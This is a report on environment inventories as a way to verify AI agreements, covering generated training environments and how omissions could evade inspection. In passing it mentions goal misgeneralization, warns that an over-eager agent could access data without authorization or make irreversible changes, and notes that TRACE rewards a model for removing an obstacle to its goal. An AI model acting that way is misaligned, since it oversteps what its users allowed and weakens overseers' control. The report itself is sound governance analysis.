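# Generated training environments and the limits of environment inventories

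## Environment inventories and what it means for one to be complete

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it attempt something, scoring the attempt with a program, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers now use it heavily on large language models, after the models have learned to predict text. An environment is the software in which a model makes its attempts. An environment inventory would be a list of all a developer's environments, handed over before training begins. The list matters to anyone who wants companies to build AI tools but not autonomous agents, because an inspector could search it for the kind of training that turns a model into an agent.

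Little published work deals directly with environment inventories. There are proposals to restrict agents, a literature on checking agreements about AI chips, and technical papers on environments, but the links between them are mostly inferred.

### How a model learns from an environment

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, give the example of a copy of a holiday-rental website. A developer connects a language model to the copy and asks it to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates. The model receives a description of the page, replies with an action such as clicking a filter or typing a date, receives a description of the updated page, and continues until it submits an answer. A small program compares the answer with the right one and returns a score, such as 1 or 0.

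The website copy is the **environment**, the software a model acts in, with a starting state, permitted actions, responses to those actions, and a score. Finding the cheapest flat is a **task**, a problem within the environment that has its own goal and scoring. The same site could host hundreds more tasks. The **grader** is the program that checks the answer. When no single answer is right, a second language model often grades the answer against written criteria. A **rollout** is one complete attempt, from the opening page to the submitted answer. The clicks, typing and page descriptions make up the **interface**, the fixed set of actions, tools and observations that an environment gives the model. Many different websites could share one interface.

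The copy also needs listings and prices, which a program may pick at random. The program starts from a number called the **seed**, and it picks the same listings whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who has both the program and the seed can rebuild the exact site that the model saw.

Learning comes from comparing rollouts of the same task. Suppose the model makes four attempts and one succeeds. The average score is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. A simple version of the algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actions in the successful rollout more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing.

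Developers therefore look for tasks that a model sometimes solves. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one said they would discard a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. So the mix of tasks in use can shift during a run even when a person chose every task in advance.

The industry uses the terms above less consistently than this report does. Barber and Denain report that some people call a single software container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a collection of containers with many tasks. Coding environments often hold one task each, while a simulated office program may hold hundreds. Two developers with the same training material could therefore, in good faith, file lists of very different lengths.

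### Why anyone would inspect environments

A developer who wants an agent has to train the model in some environment, and that environment shapes what the model learns to do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (what a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal). On their account, a language model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text has no such preference. It typically acquires one from instruction tuning and from reinforcement learning on human ratings of its answers.

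The same reasoning applies to environments. A grader that gives 1 for a completed booking and 0 for anything else records a preference, so an inspector who reads a developer's graders learns what the developer was trying to make the model pursue.

An environment inventory is evidence of what training rewarded, but much weaker evidence of what the finished system will do. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves as intended throughout training but diverges in use because it learned some other goal that happened to fit. They also point out that a plain text-predictor can act as an agent if someone wraps it in software that supplies a goal and executes its replies. Neither problem would show up in an inventory.

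Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI". One component generates theories that explain observations, and another estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Neither pursues a goal in the world. In the long-term version of the plan, they would train the system from scratch on a probabilistic objective to avoid the dangers they see in reinforcement learning. The environment inventory for such a system should presumably be empty or nearly empty.

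In *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay for the public and governments, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes instead to keep the "gates" closed to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. He counts an auction-bidding bot among the least worrying systems, since it is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. He concedes that this distinction is hard to maintain because a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous, whatever its makers intended.

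His enforcement relies on a cap on computing power, which starts at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for the total that goes into a model's output. He adds strict liability for systems with all three properties and lighter treatment for developers who can demonstrate that their system is weak, narrow or passive. An inventory would be useful here, since a claim that a model is passive invites questions about its training.

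*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further into inspection. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The parties would not trust each other, so verification is a key part of the design. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of several well-known models of 2025, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would check that these medium-sized runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. The agreement explicitly exempts application-specific systems such as self-driving cars. A whitelist of methods resembles an environment inventory,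 but approving a training algorithm doesn't determine what a developer trains the model to do with it.

To do any of this, an inspector needs to know which entries to worry about. As a working definition, an **agentic environment** is one that rewards a model for pursuing a goal over several steps by acting on tools or other software. This includes the rental site but not a set of sums that the model answers in one reply. The boundary is open to dispute, partly because Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree.

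Under a rule like Aguirre's, a single agentic environment may be harmless. A program that plays Go against a model and rewards it for winning meets the definition, yet Aguirre gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an example of an acceptable narrow tool. An inspector would worry about breadth, such as a thousand agentic environments across office work, programming and research. The inspector has to judge breadth from the whole list, so leaving entries out distorts that judgment.

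### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, verifies both that a state's declarations are correct and that they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) adapts this distinction to AI. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if nothing that should be on it is missing. The paper is about the large-scale use of AI chips, so a complete declaration there includes every large cluster and every large use of one. Applying these terms to environments extends the paper's scheme.

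Suppose a developer has promised to train no agents and files this inventory:

1. Arithmetic word problems, graded on the final number
2. School algebra, graded the same way
3. Short proofs, graded by a proof-checking program
4. Single Python functions, graded by running tests on them
5. Database queries, graded on the rows they return
6. Spreadsheet formulas, graded on the resulting cell
7. Translations of single sentences, graded by a second model
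8. Summaries of news articles, graded by a second model
9. Multiple-choice chemistry questions
10. Questions about a supplied document

An inspector opens all ten declared environments, finds that each matches its description, and confirms that the developer used each in training. But the developer also trained the model in an eleventh environment, a simulated company where the model is rewarded for finishing a project using email, files and a web browser. Every line of the declaration is true, but the declaration as a whole is misleading because it omits this environment.

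More diligence with the ten entries would not help. If one of them were false, an inspector who checked three at random would have a 30% chance of hitting it, and one who checked all ten would be certain to. For the missing eleventh the chance is zero at any sample size, because the inspector draws the sample from the list. (A developer who declared the eleventh environment openly would have filed a correct and complete list and broken the promise anyway. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate violation, honest but non-compliant, and it is the easiest of them to catch.)

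An inspector needs evidence from outside an inventory to find what it omits. For chips, such evidence exists, at least in principle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The total number of chip-hours is known, so a gap in the registry shows up as missing hours. But nobody knows the total number of environments a developer has. Environments are software, and Baker and colleagues note that chips have a large physical footprint while datasets and algorithms have a small one.

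Rollouts use chip time, so accounting for chips might expose a hidden environment indirectly, but the amounts look too small to make this easy. Barber and Denain report that Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each reinforcement learning task. At that rate, a hundred undeclared tasks would cost $240,000. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 is around $19 billion, roughly 80,000 times as much.

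Baker and colleagues say their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. A promise to use no agentic environments is a rule about all of the data, so their methods may not be able to verify it. It is unclear, though, how much a model would learn from a small violation, such as training on a hundred tasks.

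Whether an inventory is complete also depends on what it counts. Suppose the spreadsheet program in entry 6 contains, besides the formulas, three hundred tasks in which the model builds a financial report over fifty steps. Omitting them would make a list of tasks incomplete, but not a list of environments. An agreement would therefore have to specify the unit before anyone could judge whether a list is complete.

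A complete inventory would also need a definition of use. Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, but they also train models directly on successful rollouts as worked examples, so an environment can affect a model that never acted in it. The companies that sell environments often cannot tell how a customer uses them. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how use was split between examples and reinforcement learning, he said the question was "pretty hard to answer".

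### How many environments there are

An inventory of ten entries is unrealistically small. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in the following year. Barber and Denain heard that contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter and that most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Website replicas cost about $20,000 each, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost about $300,000.

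There are reported prices and budgets but no count of environments, though the prices allow a rough estimate of scale. A billion dollars spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and five million of them. A budget of that size was only under discussion, and it would buy fewer in practice because replicas and exclusive contracts cost more. Developers also build environments in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and those would not appear in suppliers' sales records.

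The growth is in the kind of environment that a tool-only rule would target. Mathematics and coding came first. By early 2026, Barber and Denain found demand moving towards office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and towards longer tasks that run across several applications. They expected the market to change considerably within a year.

An inspector with enough staff could perhaps review a million stored tasks written by people. But a growing share of tasks comes from generators, which are programs or models that produce environments or tasks. Some generators run during training, so part of what the model will train on does not exist when the developer files the inventory. Can an inventory fixed before training be complete under those conditions? If not, could the developer declare the generator instead, in a form an inspector could check?

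## Programs that generate tasks from parameters and random seeds

The simplest generator is a **procedural generator**, an ordinary program that stays the same throughout training. It builds each task from a random seed and from **parameters**, which are settings that a person chooses, such as the size of a maze. Video games have long used procedural generation to create levels and landscapes without making each one by hand.

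### One generator, step by step

A program could write puzzles for a language model in which a thief has to reach a gem in a maze with locked doors. The rules would be loosely based on Heist, one of 16 small video games that OpenAI released as Procgen with the paper *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019).

1. A developer chooses the parameters: a maze 10 cells wide and 10 high, with two locked doors.
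2. The program starts its random-number routine from the seed, say 42, and the routine produces a sequence of numbers.
3. The program builds the maze. It begins with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and goes through the walls in random order, removing a wall if the cells on either side of it are not yet connected. (This is Kruskal's algorithm, which several Procgen games use.) Then it puts the thief, gem, doors and keys in random places.
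4. The program checks that the puzzle has a solution. Kruskal's algorithm leaves exactly one route between any two cells, so a door can shut its own key in on the far side and put the gem out of reach. A search starts from the thief, collects every key it can get to, opens the matching doors, and carries on until it finds nothing new. If it has not found the gem, the program discards the maze and builds another from the next numbers in the sequence.
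5. The model replies with a list of moves. The grader replays them on the maze and returns 1 if they reach the gem without crossing a wall or a locked door, and 0 otherwise.

As with the rental site, an inspector who has the program, its settings and the seed can rebuild the puzzle exactly. Some generators check their output less strictly. Cobbe and colleagues did not guarantee that their levels could be solved, though they believed that over 99% of the levels in each game could be. An occasional impossible maze does little harm, because every rollout on it scores 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

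Suppose the developer extends the program until it has 12 independent parameters (the number of guards, the number of floors and so on), each with 20 possible values. This gives 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, combinations. An inspector reading one puzzle per second would need about 130 million years to read one puzzle for each combination, and nearly every combination yields many different puzzles as the seed varies. The program might still be a few hundred lines long. It is therefore impractical for an inventory to list every task, though it can list the program in a single entry.

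A training run that used ten million puzzles would cover at most one in 400 million of the possible combinations. A developer could list that many puzzles after training, but an inventory has to be ready before training starts, when the developer may not have generated any of them.

### From video games to XLand

Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen because agents in older tests, such as a widely used set of Atari games, kept meeting nearly identical situations and could do well by memorising them. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a random seed determines the layout, look and starting positions of each Procgen level, so researchers can generate as many levels of a game as they want. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained on small sets did much worse on the new levels, and closing the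 gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

In a second experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Developers therefore have a good reason to use generators even if they are not trying to evade inspection. An agreement that required hand-written tasks to keep inventories readable would remove the variety that lets a model learn a skill instead of a set of answers.

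Two years later DeepMind took the idea further with XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines an XLand task as a combination of a world, a game and the other players. The world is the floor plan and the starting position of everything in it. The game gives each player a goal, written as a logical formula over simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". A player earns a reward of 1 at each moment when its formula is true.

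Stooke and colleagues estimate that worlds of 9 by 9 tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ floor plans. They also estimate more than 10³⁷ two-player games, assuming about 200 simple relations and goals that offer three alternatives of three relations each. They count only games that reward different things. For example, "see a purple sphere or don't see one" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one" count as the same goal because every state of the world satisfies both. My 20¹² figure has no such correction, and many of its puzzles would differ only trivially.

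According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made 3.4 million distinct tasks. That is fewer than one in 10³¹ of the possible two-player games. The agents could also score in hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not in their training, so even a complete list of the 3.4 million tasks would not have mentioned hide and seek. From a description of the generator, an inspector could at least have learned that the agents were learning to pursue arbitrary goals among other players, which is closer to what an inspector needs to know.

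### Generators for language models

The same method now supplies tasks for language models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators, each with its own grader, for algebra, logic, geometry, graph problems, puzzles and games. The paper sorts the parameters into three groups. Difficulty parameters control properties such as word length or the number of points in a graph, structural parameters control properties such as proof depth, and stylistic parameters change the wording or variable names without making the problem harder.

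A user can generate questions with one line of code. In the example on the library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, that line selects a generator of sums about animals' legs, requests ten questions and sets the seed to 42. For problems with many correct answers, such as Rubik's Cube, the library checks a proposed solution with an algorithm instead of comparing it with a stored one.

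Stojanovski and colleagues used the algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators to train two small language models with about three billion weights each. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Meta's Llama 3.2 improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a point, less than the margin of error. These results are modest, and they don't show how much a leading developer would gain with larger models.

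In other experiments in the paper, a model trained only on algorithmic puzzles improved from 24% to 53% on the library's algebra tasks and from 1% to 23% on geometry. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which the training also rewarded. Still, the subject named in an inventory entry is a poor guide to the limits of what the model learned from it.

Newer collections are broader. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators that draw pictures and ask questions about them, producing new examples during training. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a varied collection to train models directly on correct answers, but its graders could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. An inventory limited to reinforcement learning would have to include such a generator if it were used for rewards, but could omit it if it were used only to supply correct answers.

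All of these generate problems that a model can mostly answer in one reply. RandomWorld, from Saarland University, instead generates agentic tasks (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025, *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*). It starts from 73 types, which are narrow categories of value such as a price, a month name or a film title. Each type has one small function that produces random examples and another that recognises valid ones.

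To make a tool, the program picks input and output types at random and asks GPT-4o to invent a name and description that fit them. GPT-4o then rates the result for realism, and the program discards about 89% of the candidates. When a model calls one of the remaining tools, the tool returns a random value of the right type and stores it, so that the same call gets the same answer next time.

To make a task, the program builds a chain of tool calls. It picks a length, between two and eight calls in the main experiment, and adds only tools whose inputs are already available, either from the user or from an earlier call. It replaces any call that does not contribute to the final result until every call does. Then it runs the chain, and the last output becomes the correct answer. GPT-4o then writes an instruction to match the chain without seeing the intermediate values, so the instruction can't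 reveal them. GPT-4o also attempts the task with some extra help, and the program drops the task if GPT-4o fails.

One of the resulting tasks asks for a Starbucks item whose calories match the rating of the driver on a certain Uber ride. The solution takes three calls, which look up the driver from the ride number, the rating (1.4) from the driver, and the item (a Pumpkin Spice Latte) from the rating. The request is unrealistic, but each call's output has the type the next call needs, and the model has to plan, call tools in order and carry results forward.

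The researchers generated 12,000 such agentic tasks from 556 tools, six of which they wrote by hand, and paid OpenAI about $150, or just over a cent per task. Barber and Denain found that developers paid $200 or more for a task built by people. The two kinds of task are hardly equal in quality, and the $150 doesn't include the researchers' own time and computers.

After reinforcement learning on RandomWorld tasks, a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights went from 11% to 54% on 276 new tasks built from tools it had not seen, and a similar Llama model went from 48% to 72%. Training on worked examples gave higher scores on this test, 71% for Qwen and 86% for Llama. Results on other people's tests were mixed. On ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on the hard half from 1.1% to 6.3% but lowered it slightly on the easy half. On NESTFUL,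 which tests chains of calls, Llama went from 16% of tasks correct to 10%. Training on RandomWorld clearly teaches models to do RandomWorld tasks, but the evidence that the skill carries over to other tests is weaker.

### What counts as one environment

People who build environments count them in several ways, and listing one line per generator follows only one of them. Sullivan and colleagues call each of their 12,000 tasks an environment. Procgen has 16 environments, one for each program. Hugging Face's *Reasoning Gym Environment* describes a package that wraps all of Reasoning Gym as a single environment, with the choice of generator as a setting. Stooke and colleagues describe all of XLand as one 3D environment.

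Even under a formal definition, the locked mazes can be counted as many environments or as one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and rules for how actions change the state, what the agent observes and what reward it gets. Each locked maze fits this definition, with the positions of the thief and the keys as its states. But one could also treat the layout as part of the state, and then a single environment contains every maze.

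An inventory could count tasks, parameter settings, programs or interfaces. The researchers built their generators for training rather than inspection, so the way to compare these units is to try them on awkward cases.

Suppose a developer declares a version of RandomWorld limited to one tool call per task, which is barely agentic, and then raises the limit to 50. The code is the same, but the model now trains on long tasks. Settings can matter this much in practice. Cobbe and colleagues restricted eight of the Procgen games to a single difficult level each, which made them so hard that their standard agent scored nothing after 200 million steps.

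The developer can also make an old program agentic by adding a tool. Arithmetic problems that a model answers in one reply are not agentic under the working definition. If the model can also run Python code, the same grader rewards it on the same problems for writing a program, reading the output and trying again. The arithmetic program needs no edits. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit with ready-made tools and "wrappers", pieces of code that go around an existing environment and extend it.

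In the last case, two programs share an interface. All the Procgen games have the same 15 actions and show the agent images of the same size, but in one game the agent looks for cheese in a maze and in another it shoots down enemy ships.

| Unit of the list | One-call limit raised to 50 | Python added to old sums | Two games with the same controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A new line for every longer task | A new line for every sum | A line for every level |
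| Parameter setting | A new line for every new length | A new line for every setting | Separate lines for each game |
| Program | No change | No change | Two lines |
| Interface | No change | One new line | One line |

Counting tasks or settings captures all the changes, but the list is too long for anyone to write or read. Counting interfaces gives a short list that doesn't show what the graders reward. Even that list would be long for RandomWorld, which gives the model a different selection of tools for each task, so a strict count would include almost as many interfaces as tasks.

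The program is the best of the four, since it contains both the rules for building tasks and the grader. But a bare list of programs misses exactly the two changes that could turn training for a tool into training for an agent. An entry would have to give the program together with its parameter ranges and its interface, and the developer would have to file a new one if any of these changed. Even then a developer could declare a limit of 1,000 tool calls from the start, use any part of the range, and never file anything false. (What else a generator's declaration must contain is a larger question.)

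### What a one-line entry leaves out

A fixed program undermines an inventory less than any other kind of generator does. It exists before training starts, so the developer can give it to an inspector, who can run it at any setting and look at the results. The tasks it produces during training come from the same set it could have produced beforehand, so it matters little that nobody has seen them yet.

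However, running a program does not replace reading its code. Suppose the 12-parameter maze program contained an instruction to build a quite different task whenever five of its parameters took particular values. That would affect one combination in 3.2 million, so an inspector who sampled 1,000 combinations at random would have about a 0.03% chance of finding one. A person reading a few hundred lines of code would probably notice the instruction.

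A short inventory entry such as "Reasoning Gym" does not identify the version of the code or the mixture of tasks. The library is still changing and, according to PyPI, the published version may be a few days behind the developers' own. The documentation page *reasoning gym env* describes an environment that accepts one or more generators, each with its own weight and settings, and produces 1,000 training questions by default. The same entry could therefore describe a run with 1,000 sums about animals' legs or a run with ten million strategy games.

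The number of generated tasks matters as well as their kind. When Sullivan and colleagues kept all their tools but only a quarter of the training tasks, Qwen's score on new RandomWorld tasks fell from 54% to 35%. The score barely changed when they kept a quarter of the tools and generated the full number of tasks. An inventory entry that listed every tool but not the number of tasks would have left out the figure that affected the score more.

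The entry also leaves out any rule that changes the parameters as the model improves, like the one in *RLVE* (2025), which makes problems harder once the model gets more than 90% of them right.

Some programs contain a trained model, so the code and seed don't fully determine the tasks. The other players in an XLand task are trained agents, so rebuilding the task requires a saved copy of each one as well as the program and the seed. In RandomWorld, ordinary code determines the chain of calls and the correct answer, but GPT-4o writes the instruction and influences which tools and tasks are kept. Running the same code from the same seed with a different language model would produce a different set of tasks.

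## Environments written by language models

People wrote the program behind RandomWorld, and GPT-4o supplied only names, descriptions and instructions. A language model can also write a whole environment as code, including the database, the tools, the tasks and the grader. Another program then runs the code, sends any errors back to the model to fix, and discards whatever the model can't fix.

In their survey of agentic environments, Li and colleagues sort these systems by what they start from. Some start from existing tasks, such as bug reports on GitHub, and wrap them in software a model can act on. Others make simplified copies of real websites, operating systems or games. The rest, which they call "de novo", start from almost nothing and let a model invent the environment.

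The survey doesn't discuss how to inspect these environments. An inspector can compare a wrapped bug report or a copied website with the original, but an invented environment has no original, so the inspector has to work out what it rewards from the code alone.

### Agent World Model

Agent World Model is a de novo system from the University of North Carolina and the software company Snowflake. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to have GPT-5 write 1,000 environments, which they believe was the largest open collection at the time. (A "world model" is usually a neural network that predicts what will happen next, but these environments are ordinary programs.)

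Suppose the system is building a holiday-rental service, like the copied website in the earlier example.

1. GPT-5 proposes the service. It starts from 100 popular website names and suggests similar ones. The pipeline keeps services whose users create, change or delete records, so a rental service passes and a news site doesn't. It also drops near-duplicates and limits the number of services in common categories such as online shopping.
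2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks, for example "cancel booking 418 and rebook the same flat for the following weekend". Each task must be possible through tool calls, without clicking around a page, and assumes that the user has already logged in.
3. GPT-5 designs a database with only the tables that the ten tasks need, and fills it with sample records. Booking 418 has to exist, and the flat has to be free the following weekend.
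4. GPT-5 specifies the tools, such as "search listings" and "cancel booking", and then writes the Python code behind them. The model in training can change the database only by calling these tools.
5. For each task, GPT-5 writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model reads that program's findings along with a transcript of the attempt, and gives the verdict. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1, and a failed one 0.
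6. The pipeline runs the databases, sample data and tool code as GPT-5 writes them. When something crashes, GPT-5 receives the error message and the faulty code, and tries again up to five times.

Over 85% of these components worked the first time. The finished collection has 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools, or about 35 tools per environment. The average environment has 18 or 19 database tables, 129 sample records and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

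GPT-5's fees were about $57 per 100 samples. If a sample is one environment, the whole collection cost around $570. That is far less than the $20,000 Barber and Denain reported for one website replica, though a replica also has visual pages, while these environments have only tools.

The automatic tests mostly catch code that crashes. They would miss a "cancel booking" tool that runs without crashing but cancels the wrong booking. To save money, Wang and colleagues also accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage.

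The researchers then had two language models review a sample of 100 environments. GPT-5.1 reported bugs in 74% of them and judged that 14% of the tasks were impossible as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible. The researchers traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values. Most of these bugs affect only a few tools, and only about 4% of rollouts hit an environment error during training.

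Even so, more than one task in ten apparently cannot be done as described. A developer who copied the task descriptions into an inventory would therefore unknowingly include some false entries.

Reading the code isn't enough to tell what an environment rewards either, because a language model gives the final verdict. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the model with strict checking programs, but these marked some good attempts as failures, and models trained on those scores did worse. But language models can be inconsistent judges. When GPT-5.1 judged the same attempts five times each, about 9% of its verdicts flipped, compared with 24% for an open model from Alibaba. An inspector would need to know which model the developer used, as well as see the code.

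### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues had enough computing power to train on 526 of the environments, with 3,315 tasks. They used three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Each update used 1,024 rollouts, with 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks.

The models were tested on three benchmarks that had played no part in building the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly. τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Universe uses real online services, such as services for maps and financial data.

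One comparison came from EnvScaler, a similar system that wrote 191 environments starting from existing sets of tasks. In another, called Simulator, GPT-5 made up a plausible response to each tool call. A neural network can simulate an environment this way without any environment code for a developer to list.

| Test | Weights | Before training | Simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
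| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
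| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

(Scores are percentages. EnvScaler's makers did not release a model with 14 billion weights.)

Training on Agent World Model improved every model on every test, but EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because EnvScaler's starting tasks overlap with that benchmark. On MCP-Universe, even the best model failed almost 88% of the tasks.

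Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 came from simple requests. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 54% to 80% on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but only from 44% to 45% on those that needed the most. So the training taught models to use tools reliably, but there is less evidence that it taught them to pursue goals that take many steps.

The variety of environments also mattered. The smallest model got much worse after training on only 10 environments, did far better with 100, and did better still with 526. A developer who can have GPT-5 write an environment for less than a dollar has good reason to keep adding more.

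A list of scenario names would also not show what the environments leave out. Every task assumes the user has logged in, so the model gets no direct training in respecting access limits. Wang and colleagues warn that an over-eager agent could look at data without authorisation or make irreversible changes.

### ClawEnvKit and the cost of human work

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the survey's) lets users request environments in plain language. It is built for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work with files and online services on a user's behalf.

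If a user asks for a task in which the agent forwards an invoice without emailing anyone outside the company, ClawEnvKit's parser breaks the request into an action (forward), an object (the invoice) and a constraint (no outside recipients). The generator writes the instruction, chooses the tools, creates an inbox with the invoice in it, and sets the scoring rules. If the task needs an online service that ClawEnvKit doesn't yet imitate, the generator writes an imitation, tests it, asks the user to approve it, and stores it for later tasks.

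The validator first checks the format, including that the scoring rules don't reward an action that a safety rule forbids. It then checks that the invoice, the forwarding and the ban on outside recipients all appear in the finished environment. Finally, a language model looks for impossible requests, such as reading tomorrow's email. If the environment fails a check, ClawEnvKit regenerates it up to three times before dropping the task.

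The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 1,040 environments in 18 hours for $80, or about a minute and 8 cents each. They estimate that a person needs about two hours per task, so the same number would take 2,080 hours, or a year of full-time work. They also claim their environments cost 13,800 times less than human-made ones. That would mean paying people over $1,000 per task, or $500 an hour, so the time comparison is more believable.

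Quality is harder to compare. A language model rated the generated environments slightly clearer and more coherent than those of Claw-Eval, a benchmark written by people. But the researchers note that the model couldn't inspect Claw-Eval's graders, which put that benchmark at a disadvantage.

As in Agent World Model, a language model does some of the grading. The researchers cap its share of each score at 55%, so fixed rules may determine as little as 45%, although the researchers say the rules determine most of every score.

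The researchers tested agents in these environments and don't report training on them. They propose that the same system could also supply training environments on demand, matched to whatever an agent currently does badly.

Agent World Model has 1,000 environments, each with its own database, tools and ten tasks. ClawEnvKit has 1,040 environments, but they share 15 imitation services, so under the definitions used here they are closer to 1,040 tasks in 15 environments.

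### Environments aimed at a weakness

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a system from Stanford, starts from the mistakes of the model in training, whereas Agent World Model does not account for what that model can already do. The model first attempts tasks of the kind it is meant to learn, such as customer service. A second language model then reads the attempts, lists skills, and marks each skill in each attempt as unnecessary, present or lacking.

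TRACE then looks for skills the model neglects more often when it fails than when it succeeds. Suppose the model fails 100 attempts and succeeds in 50. Checking the refund policy was necessary in 80 of the failures, and the model neglected it in 40 of those, or 50%. It was necessary in 40 of the successes, and the model neglected it in 4, or 10%. TRACE keeps a skill if the gap between these rates is at least 20 percentage points and the model neglected the skill in at least 10% of all failures. Here the gap is 40 points and the model neglected the skill in 40% of all failures, so TRACE would build an environment for checking the refund policy.

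A coding agent then receives a prompt that describes the skill, what the model does wrong and what it should do, with examples of failed attempts. The environment the agent writes must have four functions: one starts a task from a seed, one shows the model the situation, one lists the permitted actions, and one carries out an action. Because every environment has the same functions, the training program doesn't have to be changed to run a new one.

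The prompt also sets targets for difficulty. The model should succeed on roughly 30% to 60% of tasks before training, and partial successes should earn partial scores. The agent has to run at least 100 rollouts, grouped by task, and check that scores differ within more than 60% of the groups, since the model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task.

The coding agent produces a procedural generator, so a language model now does the work that people did for the maze program and RandomWorld.

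One of the skills that TRACE found is "permission error recovery". A user asks the model to turn on the wifi, but the request fails because the phone is in low-battery mode. The model reports the problem and stops. Kang and colleagues count this as a failure, since the model should have switched off low-battery mode, tried again and told the user. Recovering this way is useful in a phone assistant, but the environment rewards a model for removing an obstacle to its goal, and an inspector could not learn that from an inventory entry that read "phone settings".

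For each missing skill, Kang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model, about 5% of its size, and then taught the model when to use each one. Their main model was a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. Its score on τ²-bench rose from 32.9% to 48.2%, compared with 37.8% when they trained it directly on the benchmark's tasks and 38.4% when they trained it on Agent World Model's environments. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, its score rose from 26% to 41%, compared with 32.6% for SWE-RL, a training method specialised for software. The stronger Qwen3.6 gained less, rising from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

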